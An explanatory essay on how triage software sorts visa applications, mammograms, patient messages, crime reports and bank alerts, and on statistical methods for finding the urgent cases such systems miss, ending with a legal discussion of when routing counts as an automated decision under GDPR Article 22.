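British law generally forbids public bodies to treat people worse because of their nationality. A minister can authorise exceptions in immigration, and one authorisation allowed the Home Office to examine applications from listed nationalities more rigorously. The Home Office's triage tool automatically gave a red rating to anyone whose nationality was on the list. For everyone else, nationality could still count towards an amber or red rating.

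A nationality could get onto the list if the Home Office linked it to many "adverse events". These included overstaying, working without permission and being refused a visa. Refusals therefore helped to put nationalities on the list, and applicants of those nationalities were given a rating associated with more refusals.

An invented example shows how a nationality could stay on a high-risk list after the original problem has gone. In each of two countries, 10% of applicants fail to meet the rules, and the Home Office lists any nationality with a refusal rate above 15%. One year, a dishonest travel agent in the first country submits a batch of forged bank statements, and the country's refusal rate rises to 16%. All its applicants now get a red rating. The agent goes out of business, but officers examine red applications more sceptically. They refuse the 10% who fail to meet the rules and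 another 8% for small inconsistencies they would have overlooked in a green file. The refusal rate is now 18%, so the country stays on the list. The second country's rate stays at 10%, although its applicants are no different.

If the red rating had no effect on officers, the first country's rate would fall back to 10% and the country would come off the list. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how many refusals the red ratings caused, which the Croydon figures can't show.

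Extra scrutiny could also keep the loop going even if every refusal were correct. If 10% of applications from each of two countries had real failings, and officers found nine in ten of them in the country rated red but only five in ten in the country rated green, the refusal rates would be 9% and 5%. An analyst would conclude that applicants from the red country were almost twice as risky. Counting only what visitors did after they arrived, such as overstaying, would remove most of this distortion, because an officer's decision doesn't change whether a visitor later goes home on time.

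### The Home Office's defence and the withdrawal

The Home Office maintained that the tool allocated applications and that officers decided them. A senior manager also defended using data over officers' local knowledge, arguing that local knowledge could be inconsistent, could entrench bad habits and was no use to colleagues in another office. The manager said a rating based on known data was at least the same for everyone and could be audited.

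A second inspection partly supported this defence. In *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020) was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications and were comfortable recommending some for approval, but was less sure that they judged every green application on its merits. Inspectors heard in Croydon that 99.5% of green applications succeeded, although the daily target for green visit applications had by then fallen from 75 to 54, which allowed about eight minutes for each.

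The 99.5% grant rate for green applications often appears next to the 48.59% rate for red ones, as on the UK Human Rights Blog, but the two figures come from different inspections. In the inspection that produced the 48.59% figure, the green rate was 96.36%. Neither green figure proves that officers were careless, since a very accurate tool would also produce a very high grant rate. But at 99.5%, an officer who granted every green application without reading it would make the same decision as a careful colleague in 199 cases out of 200, so managers could not tell them apart by their grant rates.

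The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group, were more concerned about the red ratings and challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by race, that the feedback loop made it irrational, and that it encouraged confirmation bias, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), by the charity's barristers. Foxglove called the tool "speedy boarding for white people", a description the Home Office rejected, according to the BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*.

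The government's lawyers denied that the tool discriminated, but the Home Office suspended it in early August 2020, before the case was heard, and promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. So no court ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory or whether its ratings legally counted as decisions.

### The replacement

The replacement sorted applications into "non-complex" and "complex". At first, staff counted how many of four conditions an applicant met:

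- recent travel to Britain or Ireland, or recent residence in one of a group of European countries
- a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- two years of work, by the applicant or whoever was paying
- a stay of less than a month

An application that met at least three was non-complex and went to a junior officer. The others went to a more senior one.

The first version did not use nationality, but some of the conditions are easier to meet in rich countries. A trip that costs £1,500 meets the second condition only if the applicant earns at least £15,000 a year. In October 2021, the Home Office also brought back a list of nationalities that officers could examine more closely.

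*An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), by Bolt's successor David Neal, found that at the turn of that year 41 "risk profiles", covering 21 nationalities, sent matching applications to the slower, complex queue. Apart from a rule that favoured four low-risk nationalities, none relied on nationality alone, but some were broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit at a certain kind of place, because about 6% of such applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, so the other 94% went into the slower queue too. The profile did not call for any particular check, and the Home Office replied that having a more senior officer handle the case was itself extra scrutiny.

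The feedback loop was narrower but still possible. Ordinary refusals could no longer put a nationality on the new list, but the number of its people who claimed asylum could, and so could refusals under two rules about false statements and deception. An officer who looks harder at some nationalities will still find more forged documents among them.

The inspectors looked for signs that the new labels swayed officers and found none in 81 of 100 sampled cases. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the routing into account, which staff said was standard wording. Several officers said that they ignored the label, and one wouldn't "waste my time" looking into the reasons for it. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because biased officers would rarely record their bias or even notice it. A manager told Neal's team that the new system was fairer, since under the old one "red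 was refuse and green was issue". That was an exaggeration, since nearly half of Croydon's red applicants got their visas, but it still conflicts with what the Home Office had told Bolt.

The labels changed how long people waited. Neal counted 6,280 usable applications that the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022. The published standard was 15 working days, and applicants paid the same standard fee whatever their label.

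| Label | Applications | Decided within 15 working days | Took longer | Undecided at the end of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 91.9% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 29.9% | 66.0% | 4.2% |

Junior officers could only grant a non-complex application or pass it to a senior colleague, so its label had to change before it could be refused. They reclassified about one application in seven (529 of 3,620) as complex. As with the colours, disagreeing with the label put an officer at a disadvantage, because a reclassified application did not count towards a junior officer's daily target of 40 to 50. The applicant also usually waited longer than one whose application the system had labelled complex from the start.

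Extra checks could also be one-sided. For one nationality, the risk profile called for checks before anyone made a decision. A manager explained that this had created too much work, so officers now made a provisional decision first and sent the application to the checking team only if they meant to grant it. The checks could therefore overturn a planned grant but not a planned refusal.

Staff also made up their own labels. One centre sent every application from a first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, though the official guidance did not require it. In another case, staff noticed that officers kept moving non-complex applications from certain visa application centres into the complex queue, so they began sending all applications from those centres straight to senior officers. That may have saved time, but it sorted applicants by where they had applied, without the equality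 assessment that the Home Office required for an official profile.

### A trial of one reader or two

Radiologists in Sweden tested a triage label much more rigorously in the MASAI trial. In standard breast screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

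*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard two readings. The analysis left out 19 of them. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The researchers decided in advance that the results had to rule out an interval cancer rate with AI support 20% or more above that of standard screening.

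| | AI-supported | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial passed, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

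*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that in the earlier analyses, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. None of the analyses covered deaths from breast cancer, or cancers that would never have caused harm if left undetected.

Unlike the Croydon figures, MASAI shows what would have happened without the labels, at least for the system as a whole, because chance determined which women's scans got a score. A high score might have led radiologists to see cancer where there was none, much as campaigners feared that a red rating led officers to see deceit. But the rate of correctly cleared women was identical in both groups, which suggests that this was not a problem overall.

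In cancer screening, the outcome is also independent of the label. A tumour that screening misses may grow until it causes symptoms, whatever score the software gave the scan. With visas, the Home Office can count visitors who overstay, but it can't observe whether the people it refused would have gone home.

The trial's main results can't show whether women with low scores did as well as they would have with two readers, because those results combine all the women in each group. The software removed the second reader from most scans and marked suspicious areas on others, so extra cancers found with the help of the marks may have made up for some that a second reader would have caught.

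A low score also reduced human attention much less than a green rating did. A woman with a low score lost one of two radiologists, but the other still read her scan. A visa applicant had only one officer, and a green rating meant that officer spent less time on the application and was sometimes of a lower grade.

### Labels that staff see before the message

A label can also influence staff who handle every message themselves. The endocrinology clinic at Duke's health system receives hundreds of patient messages a week. A team of triage nurses answers what it can and forwards the rest. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built software that uses language models to label each message by its likely purpose, such as scheduling or a form to fill in. The nurses see the label in the inbox before they open the message.

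Staff can sort the inbox by label, handle similar requests together and look first for those that seem urgent. The team reports that the average time to deal with a message has fallen from about three days to one. This large improvement is plausible, since a nurse who answers 20 scheduling requests in a row doesn't have to keep switching between tasks. But the figure comes from the team's own before-and-after observations, and DIHI was still working on a formal evaluation in February 2026.

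The figure also can't show whether the label changes how nurses read a message. A nurse who opens a message in the middle of a batch labelled "scheduling" may look for the date and miss a symptom the patient mentions in passing. ICE analysts who see a language model's summary of a tip before its details face a similar risk.

Experiments have found that AI suggestions can mislead readers, though most of the evidence is about diagnosis, not triage. Sánchez reviews a mammography experiment and an eye-tracking study and concludes that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in the limits of AI. Sánchez treats these results as tentative, since the studies were small or lacked the comparison needed for a firm conclusion.

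People don't always follow the software, even when they should. In a randomised trial on written cases, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Long use of labels may also weaken the skills that staff need when a label is wrong. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI help found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop.

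Whether labels help a clinic overall depends on how often they are right and how strongly they sway the nurses. Let *R* be the software's recall, *h* the chance that a nurse recognises an urgent message labelled urgent, and *l* the chance that she recognises one labelled routine. The share of urgent messages that nurses recognise is

$$R\,h + (1 - R)\,l$$

If nurses would recognise a share *u* without any labels, the labels help only when

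$$R > \frac{u - l}{h - l}$$

For instance, nurses might recognise 90% of urgent messages without labels, 98% of those correctly labelled urgent and 70% of those wrongly labelled routine. The labels then help if recall, the share of urgent messages that the system labels urgent, is above about 71%. At 80% recall, roughly what DWP reports for its journal software, nurses would recognise 924 of every 1,000 urgent messages instead of 900. At 30%, the recall of Claude Opus 4.7 in the test on real patient messages, they would recognise 784.

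Even at 80% recall, the patients whom the software missed would be worse off than if there were no labels. Nurses would recognise 140 of the 200 urgent messages labelled routine, compared with 180 without labels. The clinic's overall figure would improve, and the 40 patients missed because of the labels would be hard to find.

The values of *h* and *l* here are invented, but a clinic could estimate them. It could hide the labels on a random share of messages for a few weeks, then have a senior nurse reread a sample from both groups without seeing the labels or the first nurse's decision. Comparing the two groups would show how many urgent messages nurses recognised with and without a label.

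A clinic could also ask nurses to judge each message before the label appears. Sánchez similarly suggests that doctors form their own diagnosis before they consult the software, but none of the studies reviewed had tested whether this protects patients. At Duke, this approach would also use up much of the time the labels save, because nurses would have to read every message before sorting any.

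## How to find the cases a system missed

Staff soon learn whether a flag was right, but they may never find out that an unflagged request was urgent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A decision determines which cases get a known outcome, so people can check the decision only on those cases.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses small loans to illustrate the problem. A lender's records show whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have. The lender can therefore check whether software would have been right to refuse a loan that an officer approved, but not whether it would have been right to approve one that the officer refused. Suppose officers refuse 400 of 1,000 applicants and the software would have approved 100 of those 400. The lender can't tell from its data whether all 100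 would have repaid, or none.

Any decision that screens people in or out leaves the same gap in outcome data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail would have returned for trial. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that child-maltreatment hotlines have outcomes only for the calls that staff screen in.

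Good results on flagged requests don't show how many urgent requests a triage system missed. Suppose the systems at two clinics each flag 100 messages, 40 of them urgent. The first system misses 10 other urgent messages, for a recall of 80%, and the second misses 160, for a recall of 20%. Both clinics would measure a precision of 40%, and their records of flagged messages could be identical.

Staff overrides reveal some of the missed cases, but only among requests that staff happen to read. Nurses could correct Noora Health's first triage system, and according to Jagga and colleagues, the number of false alarms stood out as the difficulty in daily use. Yet the system missed more than four in ten emergencies in the clinicians' test.

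### Reading a sample of the unflagged pile

The direct way to find missed cases is to have a qualified person read a random sample of the unflagged requests. Lawyers routinely use the same method. In a large American lawsuit, each side has to search its own files for documents the other side is entitled to see, and software sets aside those that look irrelevant. The lawyers then read a random sample of the discarded documents, a check they call an elusion test. According to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, part of the test's appeal is that when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to contain enough of them.

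The sample leads to an estimate of recall:

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{F\,p}{F\,p + U\,q}$$

Recall can be estimated as *Fp* / (*Fp* + *Uq*), where *F* is the number of flagged requests, *p* is precision, *U* is the number of unflagged requests, and *q* is the share of the unflagged sample that turns out to be urgent. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that this estimate is biased, meaning that its average over many samples differs from the true recall. For example, if a small sample happens to contain no urgent requests, the formula gives a recall of 100%.

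If 10,000 of the two million messages that DWP's journal software processes each month are urgent, the software would flag about 52,000 messages and catch 7,970 of the urgent ones, based on its published precision of 15.3% and recall of 79.7%. That recall figure may be too high. The software would miss the other 2,030 urgent messages among 1.95 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of unflagged messages would contain about one urgent message in every 960.

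A random sample of 3,000 unflagged messages would contain about three of the missed ones on average, and might contain none. If a share *q* of the pile is urgent, the chance that *n* random messages include no urgent ones is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

If the miss rate is *q*, the chance that a sample of *n* messages contains no misses falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use a rule of three, under which a sample of *n* with no misses puts the miss rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A sample of 3,000 with no misses puts the rate below one in 1,000, which still allows up to about 1,950 missed messages a month. DWP could find no misses in its sample even if the software missed a fifth of all urgent messages.

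An organisation can also start from the recall it wants to establish. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on database queries in natural language, gives the condition. If the software has caught *G* urgent cases and the target recall is *t*, it can have missed at most *G*(1 − *t*)/*t*. With *G* at 7,970, the rule of three gives these sample sizes:

| Recall to establish | Misses allowed | Size of a clean sample |
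|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,990 | 2,900 |
| 90% | 890 | 6,600 |
| 95% | 420 | 13,900 |
| 99% | 80 | 72,600 |

These sizes are enough only if the sample contains no missed messages. Under these assumptions, DWP's reviewers would most likely find about three missed messages in a sample of 3,000. If they found three, the true recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. To estimate the number of misses to within a fifth, they would have to find about 100, which would mean reading about 96,000 messages. At a minute each, that is 1,600 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Reading 3,000 a month for a year would take 600 hours and give an estimate accurate to within about a third.

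Reviewers should read the sample quickly and pass on any missed message the day they find it, because the person who sent it may still need help.

### Sampling near the cut-off

If the software scores messages well, most missed cases will have scores just below the cut-off, so reviewers can find more of them by reading more messages in that range. Suppose the 100,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores contain 1,800 of the 2,030 missed cases, and the other 1.85 million contain 230. Reviewers again read 3,000 messages, but take 1,500 from each group.

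They can expect 27 missed messages from the high-scoring group, and usually none from the rest. To estimate the total, they multiply the share found in each group by the size of that group and add the results:

$$\text{missed} \approx \sum_{b} U_b\,\frac{x_b}{n_b}$$

Here *U<sub>b</sub>* is the number of messages in group *b*, *n<sub>b</sub>* the number read and *x<sub>b</sub>* the number of those that were urgent. This estimate would typically be off by about 630, compared with 1,150 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 10,000 messages to do as well. The weighting is essential because someone who treated the 27 misses as coming from a simple random sample of 3,000 would wrongly conclude that the software missed 17,500 messages a month.

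*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends sampling by score to measure how well websites remove harmful comments. A poor classifier can't bias the estimate, because people judge every sampled comment, but it can waste their time. The gain also depends on how reviewers divide their effort. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests with 100 labelled cases in which picking cases with probability proportional to the square root of their score cut the estimation error to about a twelfth. An ordinary sample divided into groups did no better than a random one.

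Sampling more heavily near the cut-off leaves more uncertainty about the bottom of the pile. If a sample of 1,500 from the 1.85 million low-scoring messages contains no misses, there could still be about 3,700 among them, more than the simple random sample allowed in the entire pile. This is a serious worry with software that searches for phrases, because a claimant who describes an eviction in words that aren't on the list gets one of the lowest scores, not a score just under the cut-off. Heavier sampling near the cut-off is therefore a good way to decide whether to lower it, but a poor way to discover kinds of urgent message that the software doesn't recognise at all.

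*SemReuse* responds to a failed check by working through cases from the highest score down. In triage, staff would divide the unflagged requests into bands by score and sample them. If the sample contained too many missed cases to establish the target recall, they would read all of the highest band and then test what remained. They would repeat this until they reached the target or had read everything. The order of the bands has to be fixed in advance so that nobody can choose which band to read after seeing the results.

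### When the reviewers are wrong

An elusion test covers only what the software set aside, so it leaves out urgent requests that a person saw and wrongly dismissed. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes an example from a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 reviewers worked through 45,004 documents about opioids with software that learned from their decisions. The elusion test found no relevant documents among those the software set aside, which gave a recall of 100%.

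An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing what the team had decided about them. The expert judged 73 relevant, and the team had found only 64% of those. Reviewers had seen the others and marked them irrelevant, and the software learned from those marks. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the true figure could be roughly ten percentage points higher or lower, but it could not be close to 100%.

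ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses invented figures to show how much reviewers' errors can change estimated recall. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant. The software has set aside another four million, of which an estimated 80,000 are relevant, based on a sample. On this elusion test alone, recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the reviewed documents then show that 10% of those marked relevant were not relevant and 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant. Correcting for these errors lowers recall to 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

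The article's author works for a firm that advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but courts have accepted the point. In the lawsuits over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, judges rejected plans to rely on an elusion sample and required samples of all three groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, likewise advises taking a single sample from the whole collection when a review combines several methods. Three of its five authors work at Relativity, which makes the software that the Redgrave team tested.

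When a case manager in a benefits office mistakenly removes the software's flag from a message, the error is equivalent to wrongly dismissing a document. An auditor should therefore sample three groups: messages that staff left flagged, messages that they unflagged, and messages that were never flagged.

The auditor's readers also make mistakes. After seeing an AI tool's reasoning, Redgrave's expert changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant, so the first reading may have missed 10 of 83, or 12%. Cameron points out that no second expert checked the changes, so the tool may simply have persuaded the first one. If DWP's reviewers overlooked 12% of urgent messages, finding none in a sample of 3,000 would be consistent with up to about 2,200 misses instead of 1,950.

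When urgent messages are rare, reviewers distort the estimate of missed cases more by wrongly calling ordinary messages urgent than by overlooking urgent ones. In a sample of 3,000 unflagged messages with three real misses, wrongly calling one ordinary message in 1,000 urgent would add about three false misses and double the estimate. A second person should check every apparent miss. Mixing flagged messages into the sample and hiding which is which also helps, because reviewers who know that none of the messages were flagged may expect to find nothing urgent.

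### Cases that reading can't settle

A trained reader can see that a message mentions suicide, but nobody can tell from a crime report whether an investigation would have solved the crime. The only way to find out is to investigate, which an organisation can do for a few randomly chosen cases that its software would have set aside.

Kent Police in England have used a tool to help decide which minor assaults and public order offences to investigate further. The tool uses eight facts, such as whether there is a named suspect or CCTV footage, to estimate how likely a case is to be solved. If the estimate is low, staff close the case unless they find another reason to continue, such as a vulnerable victim. In the first half of 2018 the tool handled 7,947 cases, of which 3,427 went on to further investigation. Police solved a few of the others, mostly because new evidence led them to reopen the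 case, but those few couldn't show how many more they might have solved with further investigation.

*Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) reports what happened when the force sent 788 randomly selected cases for full investigation, whatever the tool recommended.

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 360 | 19 | 5.3% |
| Close | 428 | 3 | 0.7% |

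The tool would have closed three of the 22 cases that police solved, a recall of 86%. With so few solved cases, the true recall could be as low as 65% or as high as 97%. Police needed about 143 investigations per solved case among those the tool would have closed, compared with 19 among those it recommended, which still supports the tool. McFadzien and Sherman, who helped develop the tool, propose random selection as a continuing safety check.

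Random promotion is easier to justify than most experiments on the public because it only gives people more attention than they would have had, whereas a court could hardly release defendants at random to see who came back. In triage it also adds little work. If DWP's software flagged one in every 1,000 messages that scored below the cut-off, it would add about 1,950 flags a month, or 4%, to the flagged queue. On the assumptions above, about two of them would be urgent. Staff shouldn't know which flags are random, since an investigator who knows that a case scored low may try less hard and find nothing, which would seem to confirm the software's score.

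### Matching against later harm

An organisation can check later what happened to unflagged cases instead of looking into them at the time. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, did this for software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blocked heart artery by passing a catheter into it. Patients had this test after 2,437 of the emergency department visits in the data, and had neither this test nor a stress test in 65,854 others.

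The team trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. In pairs of these patients where only one got either treatment, the models gave that patient the higher score 74% to 77% of the time. For the untested patients, the researchers checked whether the scores predicted a major adverse cardiovascular event, a standard measure of serious heart trouble, within 30 days. In pairs where only one patient had such an event, the models gave that patient the higher score 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

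The reason lies in how doctors choose whom to test. They may send a patient with a normal ECG for a catheter only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. These invented figures show the effect:

| ECG | Patients | With disease | Tested | Disease among the tested | Disease among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 5 of 975 (0.5%) |
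| Abnormal | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 180 (36%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

Software trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is a sign of danger. It would be right about those patients but would rank the untested ones in reverse order of risk.

A model trained on heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which tend to show on an ECG, did much better. Among untested patients, the rate of heart trouble rose from 2.7% in the tenth it scored lowest to 30.5% in the tenth it scored highest. For a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scored tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The hospital could not have found that reversal from its records of tested patients.

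Later harm is an imperfect measure of what a system missed. Schubert and colleagues note that some missed blockages cause no event within 30 days, and some events have other causes. If a nurse finds a missed message in time, the patient comes to no harm and the software's mistake isn't counted. Much harm also goes unrecorded. A hospital can look up deaths and admissions, but a benefits office may never learn that a claimant went without food while waiting a week for a reply.

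### Planted requests, parallel running and waiting times

An organisation can send its own system invented requests whose correct label it knows, and check whether each one gets a flag, who opens it and how soon. This tests the whole route, including the staff, and quickly exposes a sudden failure, such as an update that stops the flags from appearing. The organisation can also send the same request with and without spelling mistakes, or in two languages. If it sends 60 invented requests and the software flags them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate for requests of that kind.

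Real messages may differ from planted ones. In the test on patients' messages described earlier, two language models caught every hazard in the physicians' invented scenarios but only about a quarter of those in real messages. Good planted messages copy the wording of real ones that the software has missed, so other methods have to find those first. Planted messages also take up staff time, and the organisation has to remove them before anyone sends an ambulance.

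In silent parallel running, new software labels live requests alongside the existing system, but staff don't see its labels. Reviewers then read the requests that the two systems labeled differently. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can't find a request that both systems wrongly set aside. If a developer trained both on the same past decisions, they probably miss some of the same requests.

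Dividing requests at random between two triage systems can at least show which one misses more. The reasoning comes from D'Amour's explanation of a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about staff who decide with and without AI advice, and it also applies to triage. Suppose a clinic divides its messages this way and staff find 300 urgent messages with one system and 250 with the other. The two halves should contain about the same number of urgent messages, so the second system missed about 50 more than the first. The clinic can estimate this difference without knowing how many urgent messages there were, but it can't tell how many each system missed in total.

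Checking routine logs takes less work. A request that several teams have forwarded probably had the wrong label at the start, and a missed urgent request in a low-priority queue may be among those that have waited longest. A supervisor who reads the 20 oldest unopened requests every morning may find some urgent ones while there is still time to act. These checks won't find a request that somebody closed promptly under the wrong label, because nobody forwarded it or left it waiting.

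### What to log

Most of these checks are impossible unless the organisation keeps certain records from the day the system starts, since it can't reconstruct them later. It needs:

- the original request, and the text that the software worked from after any scanning, redaction or translation
- the score, the label, the cut-off and the version of the software at the time
- any request or alert that a rule suppressed before it reached the queue
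- whether software or a person set each flag, and who changed it
- the chance that each sampled or promoted request had of being picked
- when somebody first opened the request, which teams held it and who closed it
- anything outside the request that led staff to treat it as urgent
- the eventual outcome, under a reference that links to later records.

Some organisations already keep part of the information needed to find missed cases. DWP records whether the model or a member of staff flagged a journal message, and Kent's software stores each case's score without showing it to the person entering the details.

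Staff are least likely to record information from outside the system, but it matters for any software that learns from their decisions. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct the reversed rankings by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. The rankings stayed reversed when they judged resemblance only by the data available to the model. The reversal disappeared when they used each patient's true chance of being tested, which depended on clinical signs that the model never received. A nurse who escalates an unflagged message because the patient sounded breathless on the phone last week should therefore record that reason.

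### When U.S. Bank tested below its own limits

American banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government. In a 2018 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that let it avoid trial, U.S. Bank's parent company accepted the account of its failures in the department's *Statement of Facts*. From 2004 the bank used software that scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, and set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. Although the bank grew, it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also checked transactions against 22 rules and capped the number of alerts from the six that raised the most. The bank based these limits on staffing, and for much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators.

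From at least 2007, staff sampled and investigated alerts that fell just outside the limits for several of the rules. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such alerts (36%, though the memo gives 26%) had led to a report to the government. The officer warned that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should investigate more alerts. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests put the past year's rate at 30% to 80% for the four rules tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the Treasury bureau that receives these reports, gives an average of 50%.

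About half of the alerts just beyond the limits deserved a report. The staff who set the limits wanted to change them but didn't have enough investigators, and in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The employee who wrote the minutes justified this by claiming that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the limits, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind the claim. The employee left out the main reason, the lack of staff to act on the results, partly because the bank's regulator could ask to see the minutes.

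The tests had covered only part of the problem. Once the rules had raised an alert on an account, they could not raise another for 90 days. A 2013 review of three rules estimated that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Western Union transfers by people without an account never went through the software. A report on wire transfers for June 2013 listed more than 57,000 customers with alerts, though some may have been duplicates. Staff investigated fewer than 100 of them.

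A bank's new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from its scoring software. In February 2013 the bank switched to fixed score cut-offs, but it chose them to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. Anyone who saw only the new settings would have thought the cut-offs were based on risk.

Early in 2014 a new examiner from the bank's regulator, who had once worked at the bank, found signs of the limits. The bank later had to re-examine six months of transactions without them, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, on transactions worth $719 million. About 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, far below the rate just outside the old limits. This difference is why sampling near a cut-off is worthwhile, though the comparison is rough because the review also included Western Union transfers and used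 wider rules.

Four agencies announced penalties of $613 million in February 2018, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The penalties covered both the alert limits and the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business. Ending the tests did not protect the bank. FinCEN had to show only reckless disregard or wilful blindness, and it found that the bank had ended the tests because they revealed a problem it was not fixing.

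An organisation that plans to sample its unflagged cases could avoid this position by deciding beforehand what result would make it lower the cut-off, and by budgeting for the extra staff. The number of people at U.S. Bank whose duties included investigating alerts rose from 32 in 2012 to 228 by the time of the settlement.

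## When routing counts as a decision in law

Few laws require an organisation to look for requests its software missed, but many more apply once somebody has made a decision about a person. That person may then have a right to be told about the decision, challenge it or ask for a human to review it. Organisations usually argue that staff make the decisions and the software only sorts, as the Home Office did when campaigners went to court over its colour-coding of visa applicants. If courts accept that argument, a claimant whose letter was put in the wrong pile has no decision to challenge.

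### The EU rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This right covers only decisions that have a legal effect on the person, such as refusing a benefit, or a similarly significant effect. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, including a way for the person to get a human to intervene.

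Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. Merely approving the software's output is not enough. If an officer reads the file and makes up their own mind, the usual conclusion is that Article 22 does not cover the software that sorted the file beforehand.

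That conclusion is also hard for people outside the organisation to test, because they can almost never prove whether a human really made a particular decision (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

### Five complications when a decision has several stages

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, asked how Article 22 applies when only some stages of a process are automated. They described five complications, all of which arise in triage.

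A process can involve plenty of human attention overall and still be solely automated for some people. If nurses at a clinic read 950 of every 1,000 messages, and software answers and closes the other 50, the process is solely automated for the patients who sent those 50.

It can also be unclear which step is the decision. In the Home Office's visa centres, the tool chose a colour, the colour set the officer's target time, and the officer granted or refused the visa. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", so a lawyer could argue that it was the first step or the last.

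Whether routing counts as a decision may also depend on whose harm is considered. Software might leave two messages to a benefits office unflagged, one about a new phone number and the other about an eviction that evening. This is trivial for the first claimant and serious for the second. If the legal test is what leaving a message unflagged could do, it is significant for both. If the test is what actually happened, the organisation can't know which claimant had rights until somebody reads the messages.

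An automated step can rule out an outcome before any human is involved. If software forwards ten of 200 job applications to a recruiter, the other 190 are rejected without human review, even if the recruiter chooses freely among the ten.

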